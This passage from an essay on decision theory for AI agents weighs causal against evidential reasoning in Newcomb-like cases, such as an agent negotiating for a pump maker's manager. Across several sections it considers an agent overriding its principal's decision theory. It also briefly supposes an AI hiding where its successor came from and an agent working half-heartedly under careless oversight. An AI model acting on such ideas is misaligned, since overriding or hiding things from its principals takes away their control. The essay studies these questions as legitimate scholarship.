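A principal can't choose the laws of probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain on delivery day and also a 60% chance that it stays dry. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 to get back exactly $1, so an agent that bought both tickets in deference to her beliefs would serve her badly.

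Her view is also a belief rather than a taste. She would take both boxes because she thinks it makes her $1,000 richer. If she is wrong about that, she presumably wants to know, so correcting her might follow her intent better than obeying her.

This argument assumes *realism* about decision theory, the view that there is a correct answer to which act is rational, whatever anyone thinks.

### The case for following her

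Anti-realists deny that there is such an answer. On one version of their view, CDT and EDT set different standards for a choice, and no further fact makes either one right. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, calls the two standards U-rationality and V-rationality, though he himself thought it rational to take both boxes. If the anti-realists are right, the agent has no error to correct.

Decades of disagreement among experts give this view some support but don't prove it, since an unsolved problem in mathematics has an answer even while mathematicians disagree about it. But mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof, and decision theorists have no comparable standard. The agent's judgment is also doubtful, since it may favor FDT only because of its training data, and most specialists share the manager's answer to Newcomb's problem.

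A realist can also think that the manager should decide, because the pump maker bears the loss if the agent's theory does badly. Similarly, a patient may refuse a treatment even if the doctor is right about it. An agent with good reason to think the manager is mistaken therefore has a reason to argue with her, but that does not entitle it to ignore her orders.

To treat her view as an arithmetic error, the agent would need to show her the mistake by a method she accepts. It could do that with the rain tickets. For Newcomb's problem, the obvious evidence to show her is that one-boxers end up richer.

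### Why one-boxers end up richer

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, notes that this is the only argument for one-boxing that the philosopher Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets it out as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT.
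2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT doesn't.

Both sides accept the first premise, which follows from the description of the predictor. Some versions of the argument replace the second premise with EDT's own rule, which makes them circular.

Wells argues against the second premise with a game called Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player and puts the million in the opaque box only for players with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, while green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, even though he forgoes $1,000 every month and Green couldn't have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. The predictor might scan players' brains for some feature that one-boxers tend to have, and one-boxers then win more because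 their boxes contain more money.

A defender of EDT can reply that the players in Bluecomb know the colour of their eyes. Taking one box therefore gives them no new evidence, and EDT also recommends taking both, as Wells grants. In Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't know beforehand which group she is in, and her choice is good evidence of it. The two sides were already arguing about whether the contents of the box then count as her luck or as something to her credit.

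Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took two. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, they could put their average winnings in a table:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full 90% of the time, as one-boxers find it | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Opaque box full 10% of the time, as two-boxers find it | $100,000 | $101,000 |

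Erica and Chloe agree on all four amounts but disagree about which two to compare. Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000 because those are what the two kinds of player actually take home. Chloe compares amounts within a row because only then have both players had the same opportunities.

Erica can't claim that a difference in wealth always shows who chose well. In an earlier round, both boxes were transparent, and a player called Fred saw a million dollars in one, took it, and left the $1,000 in the other. He ended up richer than Erica, whose box was visibly empty. She thinks he chose badly and says the comparison is unfair because he had different evidence.

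Chloe's measure has problems too. In another game, the predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time. Players who choose the black door average $20, but would have averaged $80 with the white door in the same rounds. The reverse is true for players who choose white. Both doors are therefore wrong choices by Chloe's measure, and she spends the rest of the conversation trying to repair it.

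Lewis considered whether one-boxers should at least admit that a good enough predictor can reward irrational people, and he reluctantly concluded that they needn't. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million dollars for anyone she expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box becomes excellent evidence of a million dollars, so EDT calls it rational. The same happens if the choice is taking both, so no such predictor is possible. An evidential reasoner who faces a single choice therefore never expects the act she considers irrational to earn more, whereas a causal reasoner can. Lewis called the result a standoff.

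### A success argument against EDT

Wells thinks an argument of this kind can succeed if everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructs one that counts against EDT. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player must take the box, either for free or for $3,000, and paying looks pointless.

Now add a predictor who has foreseen whether the player will pay, and who controls a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and the player will take it free. She turns it off if the box holds the bill and the player will pay. In the other two cases she tosses a coin. If the predictor is always right, EDT gives these expected results once the player has seen the light:

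| | Pay $3,000 | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends paying in both cases. For example, if the light is on, paying shows that the box holds the cheque, while taking it without paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. But a player who always pays loses $2,000 on average. Wells also lets players spend $2,000 to choose without seeing the light. An evidential reasoner who foresees what she would do after looking accepts that offer, takes the box without paying for it, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal reasoner looks, takes the box without paying, and gains $1,000 on average. The evidential reasoner can't blame unequal opportunities, because the same fair coin filled everyone's box.

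She could say that she chose well each time and suffered only because she couldn't bind her later self. Causal decision theorists said the same about Eve and her apple. An agent that uses updateless EDT also avoids the problem, because it compares policies before seeing the light. Paying never changes the contents of the box, which the coin flip determined, so the best policy is never to pay. The argument counts against EDT in its usual form, but it gives the manager no reason to prefer CDT to updateless EDT.

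An agent that wanted to correct her could show her all of this, and it might change her mind. But her case differs from the rain tickets, where she would lose money by her own reckoning.

### Attitudes to risk

People also differ in how they treat risk, and an agent that invests or bargains for someone needs to know that person's attitude to it. In an example from Buchak, Alice would rather have $50 for certain than a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and the second $50 is worth less to her than the first. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he makes the same choice because he wants to be sure of getting something. If utility measures how much a person values each outcome, standard theory can explain Alice's choice but not Bob's.

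Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that allows for both. It adds a risk function r, which sets how much weight a person gives to a benefit that she has probability p of receiving. For a gamble with two outcomes:

Value = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better − utility of the worse)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely benefits count for less than their probability, and the person avoids risk. Buchak's main example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up will give at least 1, has an 80% chance of giving at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1:

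Ordinary expected utility = 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

With r(p) = p²: 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

Someone with the first attitude joins the start-up, and someone with the second takes the job, though they agree about how good and how likely each outcome is.

Buchak argues that it can be rational to prefer a guaranteed moderate success and also rational to prefer a chance of a great one. Values and probabilities alone don't determine which to prefer, so people have to decide that as well. Standard theory requires everyone to decide it in the same way. *Risky Business* contrasts this requirement with the freedom the theory gives people in what they value.

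Other philosophers are less convinced. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that if a person departs from expected utility, her ranking of acts won't match her own estimates of their value. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) finds standard theory too strict but also objects to Buchak's, because it allows someone to be indifferent between two options but not between either option and a random choice of the two.

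The comparison supports following the manager in one respect. If Buchak is right, a person's values and beliefs may not settle how she should pursue her ends, and a faithful agent should then choose as she would. An investment adviser would be overstepping if he put a cautious client's savings into start-ups because they scored 4.01 and the alternative scored 4.

A cautious client knowingly accepts a lower average outcome because she values a better worst case. The manager who withholds the cost data doesn't think she is giving up anything. She thinks disclosing is a mistake because it yields less profit, and her evidential critics think the same about withholding.

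An agent can also learn a person's attitude to risk more easily than it can learn whether she reasons evidentially or causally. Buchak proves that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, they determine her risk function uniquely, so an agent could infer it from enough choices between gambles. But an agent could not tell from a hundred motor deals whether the manager was selfish and evidential or generous and causal.

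### One user or all of them

Another question is whose attitude to risk counts. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem* in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for whoever controls many such agents at once, such as a developer or regulator.

In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5), but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. A developer, however, might have to set one rule for a hundred independent cases like this. Caution looks unreasonable from the developer's position, because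 always taking the chance saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always choosing the certain rescue, and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. If staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two, a driver may reasonably stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

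Thoma thinks there is a serious drawback whether agents stand in for their users or for developers. If agents stand in for users, developers should perhaps offer personal risk settings, and more people will almost certainly die as a result. If agents stand in for developers, companies and governments will make choices that people used to make for themselves, and users will have to live with decisions they would have rejected. Thoma finds some support for having agents stand in for users in the liberal idea that the powerful shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. That idea applies to decision theory too, since reasonable people disagree about Newcomb's problem.

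Letting each principal choose a personal setting would work differently for the cost data. Thoma's cases are independent of one another, so a cautious coordinator gains nothing when other centres take risks. But two copies that negotiate with each other affect each other's principals. Managers who accept causal decision theory would therefore vote for a rule that made every copy disclose, even if each would set their own agent to withhold. Thoma mentions a similar proposal for cars, in which drivers who would each choose a selfish setting all do better under a compulsory altruistic one.

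A developer could overrule the manager's instruction about the cost data and still do what she would vote for. She might object if her agent then met a rival's agent that withheld its data, because she would bear a loss from a rule that makes sense only across many users. Thoma holds that people responsible for a choice have some claim to have it judged from their own position.

### Advice to a chooser and a design for an agent

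When the manager answers Newcomb's problem, she gives her opinion about what someone in front of the boxes should do, which doesn't directly tell us what sort of agent she wants. Barnett separates the search for an ideal theory of rationality from the question of what to program into an AI, and notes that different objections count against each. A designer can ignore a problem that no AI will ever face, even if it is a counterexample to a theory of ideal rationality.

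An adviser treats the chooser's situation as fixed, including any predictions others have already made. A designer can ask how well an agent would do across all the situations it might meet, some of which arise only because people predicted what the agent would do.

The argument from success changes if the predictor examines the agent after the manager has chosen it. Choosing a one-boxing agent then causes the opaque box to be full 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a two-boxing agent. Chloe could no longer object to comparing $900,000 with $101,000, because the manager's choice determines which row of the table she is in. When the agent is designed before the prediction, causal and evidential reasoners can agree that the agent that earns more is the better choice.

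The agent could therefore correct some of the manager's instructions by her own standards. If she orders it to always follow CDT, it can point out that CDT favours sending an agent that pays bonuses if the supplier hasn't yet made its prediction, much as it might correct an error in an invoice. It can't make the same argument about the cost data if the supplier has already chosen an agent that can't inspect or predict hers. In that case, it would need to persuade her to change her decision theory.

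In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest another way to choose a design. They argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that everyone affected could agree on, rather than one person's preferences. Such a norm might require assistants to pay every bonus they offer. An agent could follow it without deciding whether its principal's theory was correct. But the affected parties, including customers who pay more when suppliers cooperate, would still have to agree on a norm for the cost data.

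### Whether to tell the principal

In one DTBench question, a programmer named Alice has written a program to train an AI agent, and she asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns that the program won't behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the training will make the agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her about this.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" in all four attempts. The benchmark scores this as the CDT answer, but Cooper, who works on the benchmark with Oesterheld, calls the question confounded because the answer depends on more than which theory a model prefers. Someone who favours EDT might still answer no, because the agent will only sort photographs and never meet a predictor, or because "must" is too strong for a point Alice may not care about.

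If there is one correct theory, the assistant's duty seems to depend on which it is, because the program has a bug if EDT is correct but not if CDT is. An assistant that reasons this way will warn Alice only about theories it considers wrong, and so will steer her towards its own view without her knowing she had a choice. If the theory is partly hers to choose, the assistant should mention a strong push towards either one, provided the agent will deal with copies or predictors. This policy seems better even for a realist, since the assistant could be wrong about which theory is correct. Alice also asked about behaviour she wants, and she can't say whether she wants this behaviour until she knows about it.

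Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an adviser disagree directly but without lecturing, do so more readily when the stakes are high, and then normally help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user. The pump maker's agent could briefly warn the manager that it expects a copy of itself to disclose if it does, and that her rule will probably cost the company $20,000. It could add that a causal decision theorist would support her rule. If she keeps the rule, the agent should withhold the data.

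Buyers could use similar information when choosing an AI model. Epoch AI's public chart of DTBench results shows how many capability questions each model answers correctly, which measures how well it understands the theories. The share of each model's attitude answers that agree with EDT appears only in the data export, so a manager who looks only at the chart cannot tell which theory a model is likely to follow when it handles her money.

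## Deferring to what the principal would conclude on reflection

The pump maker's agent could try to predict what the manager would think about Newcomb's problem if she had as long as she liked to consider it, rather than follow her present view or its own. It would then share the cost data with a copy of itself only if it expected her to approve in the end.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, turns this idea into a rule. It extends what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would determine it. Christiano had already specified one such process in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), though he didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

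### Judging acts instead of worlds

If reflection settles only the principal's values, the rule is:

U(w) = how good the principal would judge world w to be, after idealised reflection

Choose the act a with the highest E[U(w) | do(a)]

A world here is a complete way that things might turn out. The agent doesn't need a list of the principal's values, but it still needs a decision theory, because someone has to say what "given do(a)" means and how likely each world is. Christiano would rather leave those questions to reflection too, so he has the principal judge the act itself:

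U′(a) = how good the principal would judge act a to be, after idealised reflection

Choose the act a with the highest E[U′(a)]

The agent doesn't know her verdict, so it averages over the verdicts it considers possible. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that she would come to accept evidential reasoning. If the two copies choose alike 90% of the time, she would then rate disclosing the cost data 14 (thousand dollars) above withholding it. Otherwise she would accept causal reasoning and rate it 10 below:

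Expected advantage of disclosing = 0.7 × 14 − 0.3 × 10 = 6.8

The agent discloses without anyone having to choose between CDT and EDT first. The calculation assumes that a thousand dollars is worth the same under either theory.

Christiano expects an AI to do any work he would have done on these questions at least as well as he could, and to behave sensibly while it remains unsure. He also thinks acts may be easier to judge than worlds. Worlds are vast, and the principal might have to become a very different person before she could assess them. To judge an act, she must understand its consequences, but she needs to be only as wise as the agent, because the agent can't base its choice on merits it can't anticipate.

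Christiano admits that telling an agent to do what its principal would approve of "feels like a bit of a cheat", since redefining the goal doesn't make it easier for the agent to work out what its acts would lead to. He also concedes that a superintelligent system is unlikely to score every possible act and take the best, because it must also decide what to think about. Its designers might need a goal such as "make the world better" to organise its many parts, and "do what she would approve of" might not organise them as well. Christiano considers this difficulty the best reason to study decision theory now, though he isn't convinced that people must work on it themselves rather than leave it to AI.

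### What she knows when she judges

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer uses one decision theory to score acts, and the agent may use another to choose them. Which theory determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer looks at.

Suppose the manager sends an agent to face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If she scores the agent by the money it brings back, her own decision theory doesn't affect its choice. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

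If the manager scores the choice before anyone opens the box, the agent's decision theory has no effect on what it chooses. An evidential manager gives one box a score of 900,000 and two boxes 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal manager scores two boxes 1,000 higher than one, so even an evidential agent takes both. The causal manager knows that an agent that took both boxes probably earned little, but if her scores reflected that, the agent would take one box, which she considers a mistake.

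This result supports Christiano's proposal, provided that the reflecting principal knows only what the agent knew. If idealised reflection included learning what was in the box, she would rate taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, whether the box was full or empty and whatever decision theory she held. The agent would then have to decide whether its own choice is evidence about how high her ratings will be. An evidential agent would say yes and take one box, and a causal agent would take both. The choice would therefore depend on the agent's decision theory instead of the principal's.

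Companies usually judge negotiators by results. A manager who rates her agent on quarterly profits lets the agent choose the decision theory, probably without meaning to. She could choose it herself by rating each decision before the results arrive, but Oesterheld notes that such ratings are less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. His proofs don't cover copies whose choices match only because they run the same code, as in the cost-data example, although he expects his conclusions to hold for them too.

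### One principal, two verdicts

Christiano's rule applies to individual acts, but a principal can approve of a policy and still disapprove of an act it requires. Suppose the manager would be a causal decision theorist after reflection. On Monday she would choose an agent whose policy is to pay the bonus on Friday, but on Friday she would consider the payment a waste. An agent that follows U′(a) on Friday would therefore keep the money. A supplier who knows this never rushes the motors, and the manager would wish she had given the agent a different rule.

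Christiano makes a similar point in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that follows their theory, because the results would be bad. He thinks the dispute about updateless reasoning is largely about how to use the word "right", and that people who ask how to build an AI should mostly agree on updateless reasoning. He considers the choice between causal and evidential reasoning more open.

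The agent could instead ask which policies she would approve of. This makes no difference if she would end up accepting updateless reasoning, since she would already approve of Friday's payment as part of the best policy. But if she would end up accepting CDT, the choice of question determines whether the supplier gets paid. Someone therefore has to make that choice, and asking what she would conclude about it raises the same problem again.

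### Reflection that ends in different places

Reflection may also lead the principal to more than one possible conclusion. Specialists who have reflected on Newcomb's problem for whole careers still disagree about it, and ordinary people's answers may depend on the question they answered just before. For example, a manager who first considers what happens when the predictor is wrong might never reach the conclusion she would have reached if she had first compared the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers.

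A principal reflecting on her views would judge each change in her thinking by the standards she held at that moment. Causal and evidential reasoners can want different agents, and they could also favour different changes to their own thinking, so more time to reflect wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same conclusion.

An agent that defers to what its principal would conclude on idealised reflection has to define that reflection, including how long it lasts, what she reads and whom she talks to. If she has never chosen a decision theory, she is unlikely to have decided how she would choose one. The definition can also build in the assumptions of whoever writes it. For example, if it says that she reasons with exact probabilities, she can never conclude that exact probabilities are the wrong tool for predicting how an unfamiliar AI bargains.

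The choice of procedure hardly matters when every plausible one leads to the same verdict. The managers in all these examples would probably want their agent to pay a bonus if the supplier were still deciding whether to trust the agent. But they might never agree about the cost data.

### When the counterparty won't wait

In the interview, Christiano suggests that, as an approximation, an agent could meanwhile weigh the direct consequences of a decision together with the consequences of others having believed it would decide that way. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should consider that nobody would have told it to a person known to reveal secrets. By this rule the agent pays the bonus, because paying costs 5 and being expected to pay is worth 50. But the rule is close to updateless reasoning, so an agent that adopts it favors one decision theory until the reflection is over.

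Suppose rushing the motors costs the supplier $4,000, and it must book factory time by noon. The pump maker's agent offers the unenforceable $5,000 bonus, but adds truthfully that it will pay only if it concludes that its manager would approve on reflection. Both sides put the chance of that at 70%. In thousands of dollars:

Supplier's expected gain from rushing = 0.7 × 5 − 4 = −0.5

The supplier declines because it would need a chance above 80%. At three o'clock the agent finishes thinking and concludes that the manager would have approved. By then the company has lost the $45,000 it would have gained from early delivery, net of the bonus.

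The agent could have avoided this by asking at eleven o'clock whether to bind itself to pay. An updateless principal would approve, and so would a causal one, because the commitment would cause the supplier to rush. The agent could therefore act without knowing which she would become, provided it noticed the deadline and had a way to bind itself, such as putting the money in escrow. But if the supplier had made its decision the week before by studying the agent's design, causal and updateless principals would disagree even at eleven o'clock.

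Threats are harder to handle this way. The stranger who threatens fake reviews needs only a little more than a one-in-six chance of being paid, so an agent that hasn't decided whether to pay is a good target. Committing in advance to refuse would help only if he checks for such commitments before choosing his victims. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the general difficulty. An agent that keeps thinking learns of other agents' commitments and gives in to them, so it has to decide how long to think before making its own.

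An agent that commits early may later find that it overlooked a better policy. For example, it might commit to accepting any share above 20%, and later think of accepting unfair demands only some of the time. It could allow itself to change its policy when it finds a flaw in its reasoning, but not when it learns what the other side has demanded. Counterparties would then try to persuade it that its reasoning was flawed.

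### Whether capable systems can work it out later

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has described a worry behind early AI safety research. If people built a superintelligent AI before solving decision theory, it might give in to threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Such losses could be permanent if the AI acted for everyone.

An AI that notices others can exploit its decision theory might still not fix it, because it would judge each repair by the theory it already had. Suppose an AI that uses causal decision theory must divide $10 with an opponent that predictably refuses anything below $9.99. The AI offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. If it believes the opponent would treat any successor it built the same way, it expects to gain nothing by building a tougher one. The AI might escape by hiding where its successor came from, or it might already be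 powerful enough to stop such an opponent from ever existing.

Dai is less worried that an AI would settle on CDT than that it would make subtler mistakes through bad philosophy. For instance, it might simulate a counterparty for too long, which would give the counterparty a reason to commit to a one-sided deal. Ideally, Dai would like an AI to solve decision theory by doing philosophy well. But in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai doubts that anyone can make AI good enough at philosophy in time. Making an AI look competent may be much easier, which would create false confidence. Dai's first choice is therefore to pause AI development, and making AI better at philosophy is part of the fallback plan.

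The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI philosophy in *Can AI do philosophy?*, but doesn't guarantee that AI will answer every question. The main obstacle is that people generally can't verify philosophical answers. A Forethought podcast raises the related question of whether anyone could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives a reason to think early mistakes might be survivable. An agent that acts on its overseer's approval can change its own decision procedure. If the overseer judges its acts carelessly, the agent will probably work half-heartedly rather than turn against her, and she will soon notice. This is reassuring for a company buying motors, which can lose money on one deal and correct its agent before the next, but less so when the mistake is an irrevocable promise or a refusal that leads someone to carry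 out a threat.

### When to trust the agent's judgement

A principal might let the agent decide without any prediction of what she would conclude on reflection. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when this is rational if she is unsure of the agent's beliefs and preferences.

They begin with an agent that shares her values. She *totally trusts* it if, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

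Her expectation of X, on learning that the agent expects at least t, is at least t

As Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, this condition holds exactly when she would be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent. It is very demanding. Suppose an agent says it is 99% sure that a motor will fit, and agents this confident are right only 80% of the time. The manager could still let it make a bet that wins or loses $1,000, since she would gain $600 on average. But it would also take a bet that wins $1,000 if the motor fits and loses $10,000 if it doesn't:

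Agent's expectation = 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 890

Manager's expectation = 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,200

One such bet is enough to rule out delegating everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from the principal's, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. If she learned the agent's beliefs and values and then strictly preferred one act to another, the agent would have to strictly prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.

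Deferring to the agent on only particular kinds of decision requires much less. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely, and the agent says either 60% or 40%. She knows that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never rains when it says 40%. The agent's forecasts are much too cautious, and she would disagree with it about some bets if she heard them. Yet if she lets it choose whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, she never does worse on average than if she chose without its forecast, whatever the ticket's price.

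Better information can also make up for somewhat different values, though not always. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, Alice does best by always opening it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, letting him decide whether to open it would earn her 2.33. But he values either every result 4 more than she does or every result 3 less, with equal probability, which reduces her average to 1.92, so she should open the box herself.

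An agent may also have access to better opportunities than its principal, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. Bob might be able to open boxes that Alice can't, and if those boxes are good enough, she should delegate even if he charges a fee. Reach can also make things worse. A company that delegates to an AI agent can approach more suppliers, but it may also face copies of that agent and strangers who have practiced their threats on a copy. Delegation therefore creates some of the cases in which the decision theories disagree.

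The total-trust theorem doesn't determine whom the manager should trust in those cases. In its framework, each option has a payoff in each possible state of the world, and the probabilities of the states are the same whichever option the chooser takes. CDT likewise keeps the probability that the opaque box is full fixed, while EDT changes it according to the choice. The manager and her agent could therefore share every value and every belief about motors, suppliers and copies, and still disagree about whether to disclose the cost data.

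For small, repeated errands, the principal can learn whether to delegate by trying it and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues report that a standard learning method found the best choice in preliminary simulations, but they expect trial and error to help less as the stakes rise. Trial and error also can't show the principal which decision theory is right, because causal and evidential reasoners would still disagree about what an agent's higher earnings prove.

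## Hedging when the principal has no settled view

Suppose the pump maker's agent has an hour to decide whether to show its cost data to a copy of itself. The manager is on a plane, and nothing in the agent's records shows what she thinks about Newcomb's problem. The agent could guess her view and act on that, but she may not have a view.

### An unknown view and a missing one

The manager an agent acts for may have decided in a philosophy course twenty years ago that two-boxing was right, and never mentioned it at work. Her view is then a fact the agent doesn't know, and a probability is a good way to express that uncertainty. If the agent assigns a 70% probability to that view for managers with records like hers, about seven in ten of them should hold it, and anyone can check by asking them. She may also be undecided but lean towards CDT, and the agent can estimate that leaning because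 it is also a fact about her.

The principal may never have considered whether to accept EDT or CDT. She then accepts neither, so assigning a 50% chance to each doesn't describe her views. The agent could instead estimate what she would say if asked, but the two game-show experiments produced opposite majorities, so her answer might depend more on the question than on her. It could estimate what she would conclude after idealised reflection, as in indirect decision theory, though reflection may not lead to a single answer. Or it could estimate how likely EDT is to be correct, but that would be the agent's opinion or its developer's.

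If the manager has a view, the agent can fail her by acting against it, and gathering more evidence about it makes that less likely. If she has none, disclosing and withholding may both be compatible with everything she wants, and reading more of her old emails won't reveal a preference. The agent can still use weights, but they would be a way of choosing for her and wouldn't measure anything she believes.

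### Weighing each theory by its stakes

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explores the idea that rational choice should take uncertainty about decision theory into account. In the simplest version, the agent values an act under each theory and weights the results by its *credence*, or degree of belief, in that theory. If c is its credence in EDT and the rest is in CDT:

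Weighted value of a = c × EU(a) under EDT + (1 − c) × EU(a) under CDT

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time and $1,000 in the transparent box. EDT values one box at $900,000 and two at $101,000 (the sure $1,000 plus a 10% chance of the million). It therefore favours one box by $799,000, while CDT favours two by $1,000. One box has the higher weighted value if:

799,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

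800,000c > 1,000

c > 0.125%

Now put $500,000 in the transparent box. EDT still values one box at $900,000, but two boxes are now worth 500,000 + 100,000 = $600,000, so its advantage for one box falls to $300,000. CDT's advantage for two boxes rises to $500,000:

300,000c > 500,000(1 − c)

800,000c > 500,000

c > 62.5%

With this predictor, an agent takes one box if its credence in EDT exceeds the sure amount divided by $800,000. In the 2020 survey, 21% of decision theorists chose one box. An agent that used 21% as its credence in EDT would take one box in the first case and both in the second.

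MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend this sort of hedging in *The Evidentialist's Wager* with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems reckless, even to someone who leans towards CDT. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million doses and the gum. Leaving the certain doses behind seems reckless. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two, so a person who takes one box in the first case and two in the second appears to be responding to how much is at stake according to each theory. In the researchers' experiment, people took one box more often when more was at stake according to EDT.

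They also imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that settles which theory is correct. Someone deciding how to save lives, and unsure which theory to trust, should surely buy it. But EDT ranks buying the book and then taking one box below just taking one box, and CDT ranks buying the book and then taking both boxes below just taking both. A rule that recommends buying the book therefore has to account for uncertainty about which theory is correct.

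Stakes may also explain why people's intuitions seem to favour different theories in different puzzles. In the Psychopath Button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths and is almost certain he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing, which most people think is a mistake. In the smoking lesion, most people agree with CDT. MacAskill argues that someone who gives both theories some weight can consistently have both reactions. He also thinks this helps CDT, because a preference for one box in the standard Newcomb problem is weak evidence for EDT if a 0.125% credence in EDT is enough to produce it. With a 90% accurate predictor, a balanced test would have $400,000 in the transparent box, so that EDT favoured taking one box by as much as CDT favoured taking both.

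Suppose the supplier's agent in the motor deal is an exact copy of the buyer's agent. Disclosing the cost data is then worth $20,000 more than withholding it under EDT, and $10,000 less under CDT. With credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, disclosing has the higher expected value if 20,000c > 10,000(1 − c), that is, if c is above one third.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues go on to argue that altruists should usually follow EDT even if they think it is probably wrong. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of the cure. The opaque box holds ten if a 99% accurate predictor expected the chooser to take it alone. Each dose saves a life:

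EU(one box) under EDT = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

EU(two boxes) under EDT = 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1

Taking one box is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and taking both is better by 1 life under CDT. A chooser with 1% credence in EDT weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for one box against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for both, and so takes both.

Now suppose that many people elsewhere, including in the future, face similar choices and think in similar ways. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that they will do the same and save more lives. Under CDT, the chooser has no effect on them, so the stakes remain at 1. To reverse the decision, EDT's stakes must grow by a factor of 0.99/0.088 = 11.25. The chooser's own decision accounts for 1, which leaves 10.25 for the others. If taking one box makes each of them just 1 percentage point more likely to take one, 10.25/0.01 = 1,025 people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider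 such numbers conservative, since Earth alone might support 10 quadrillion future lives. The argument also works for FDT, because FDT too counts correlations that aren't causal.

A popular AI model may well have more than 1,025 correlated copies at work in a single week, but the wager also assumes altruism, and that premise fails for the pump maker. Other copies' deals enrich other companies, so the pump maker's stake under EDT stays at 20. An agent that applied the wager anyway would replace its principal's wish for profit with a concern for everyone. A charity that valued the supplier's gain as much as its own wouldn't need the wager to decide whether to disclose the cost data, because CDT would already recommend disclosing it.

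Another premise is that similar choosers outnumber people who tend to do the opposite. If the two groups were exactly equal, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would decide the choice. If opposite choosers outnumbered similar ones, EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that people have no special reason to expect most others to be their opposites. That seems reasonable for strangers in general, but a negotiating agent should be more careful, since its rivals may have trained their models to exploit its habits.

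### Common scales and tiny credences

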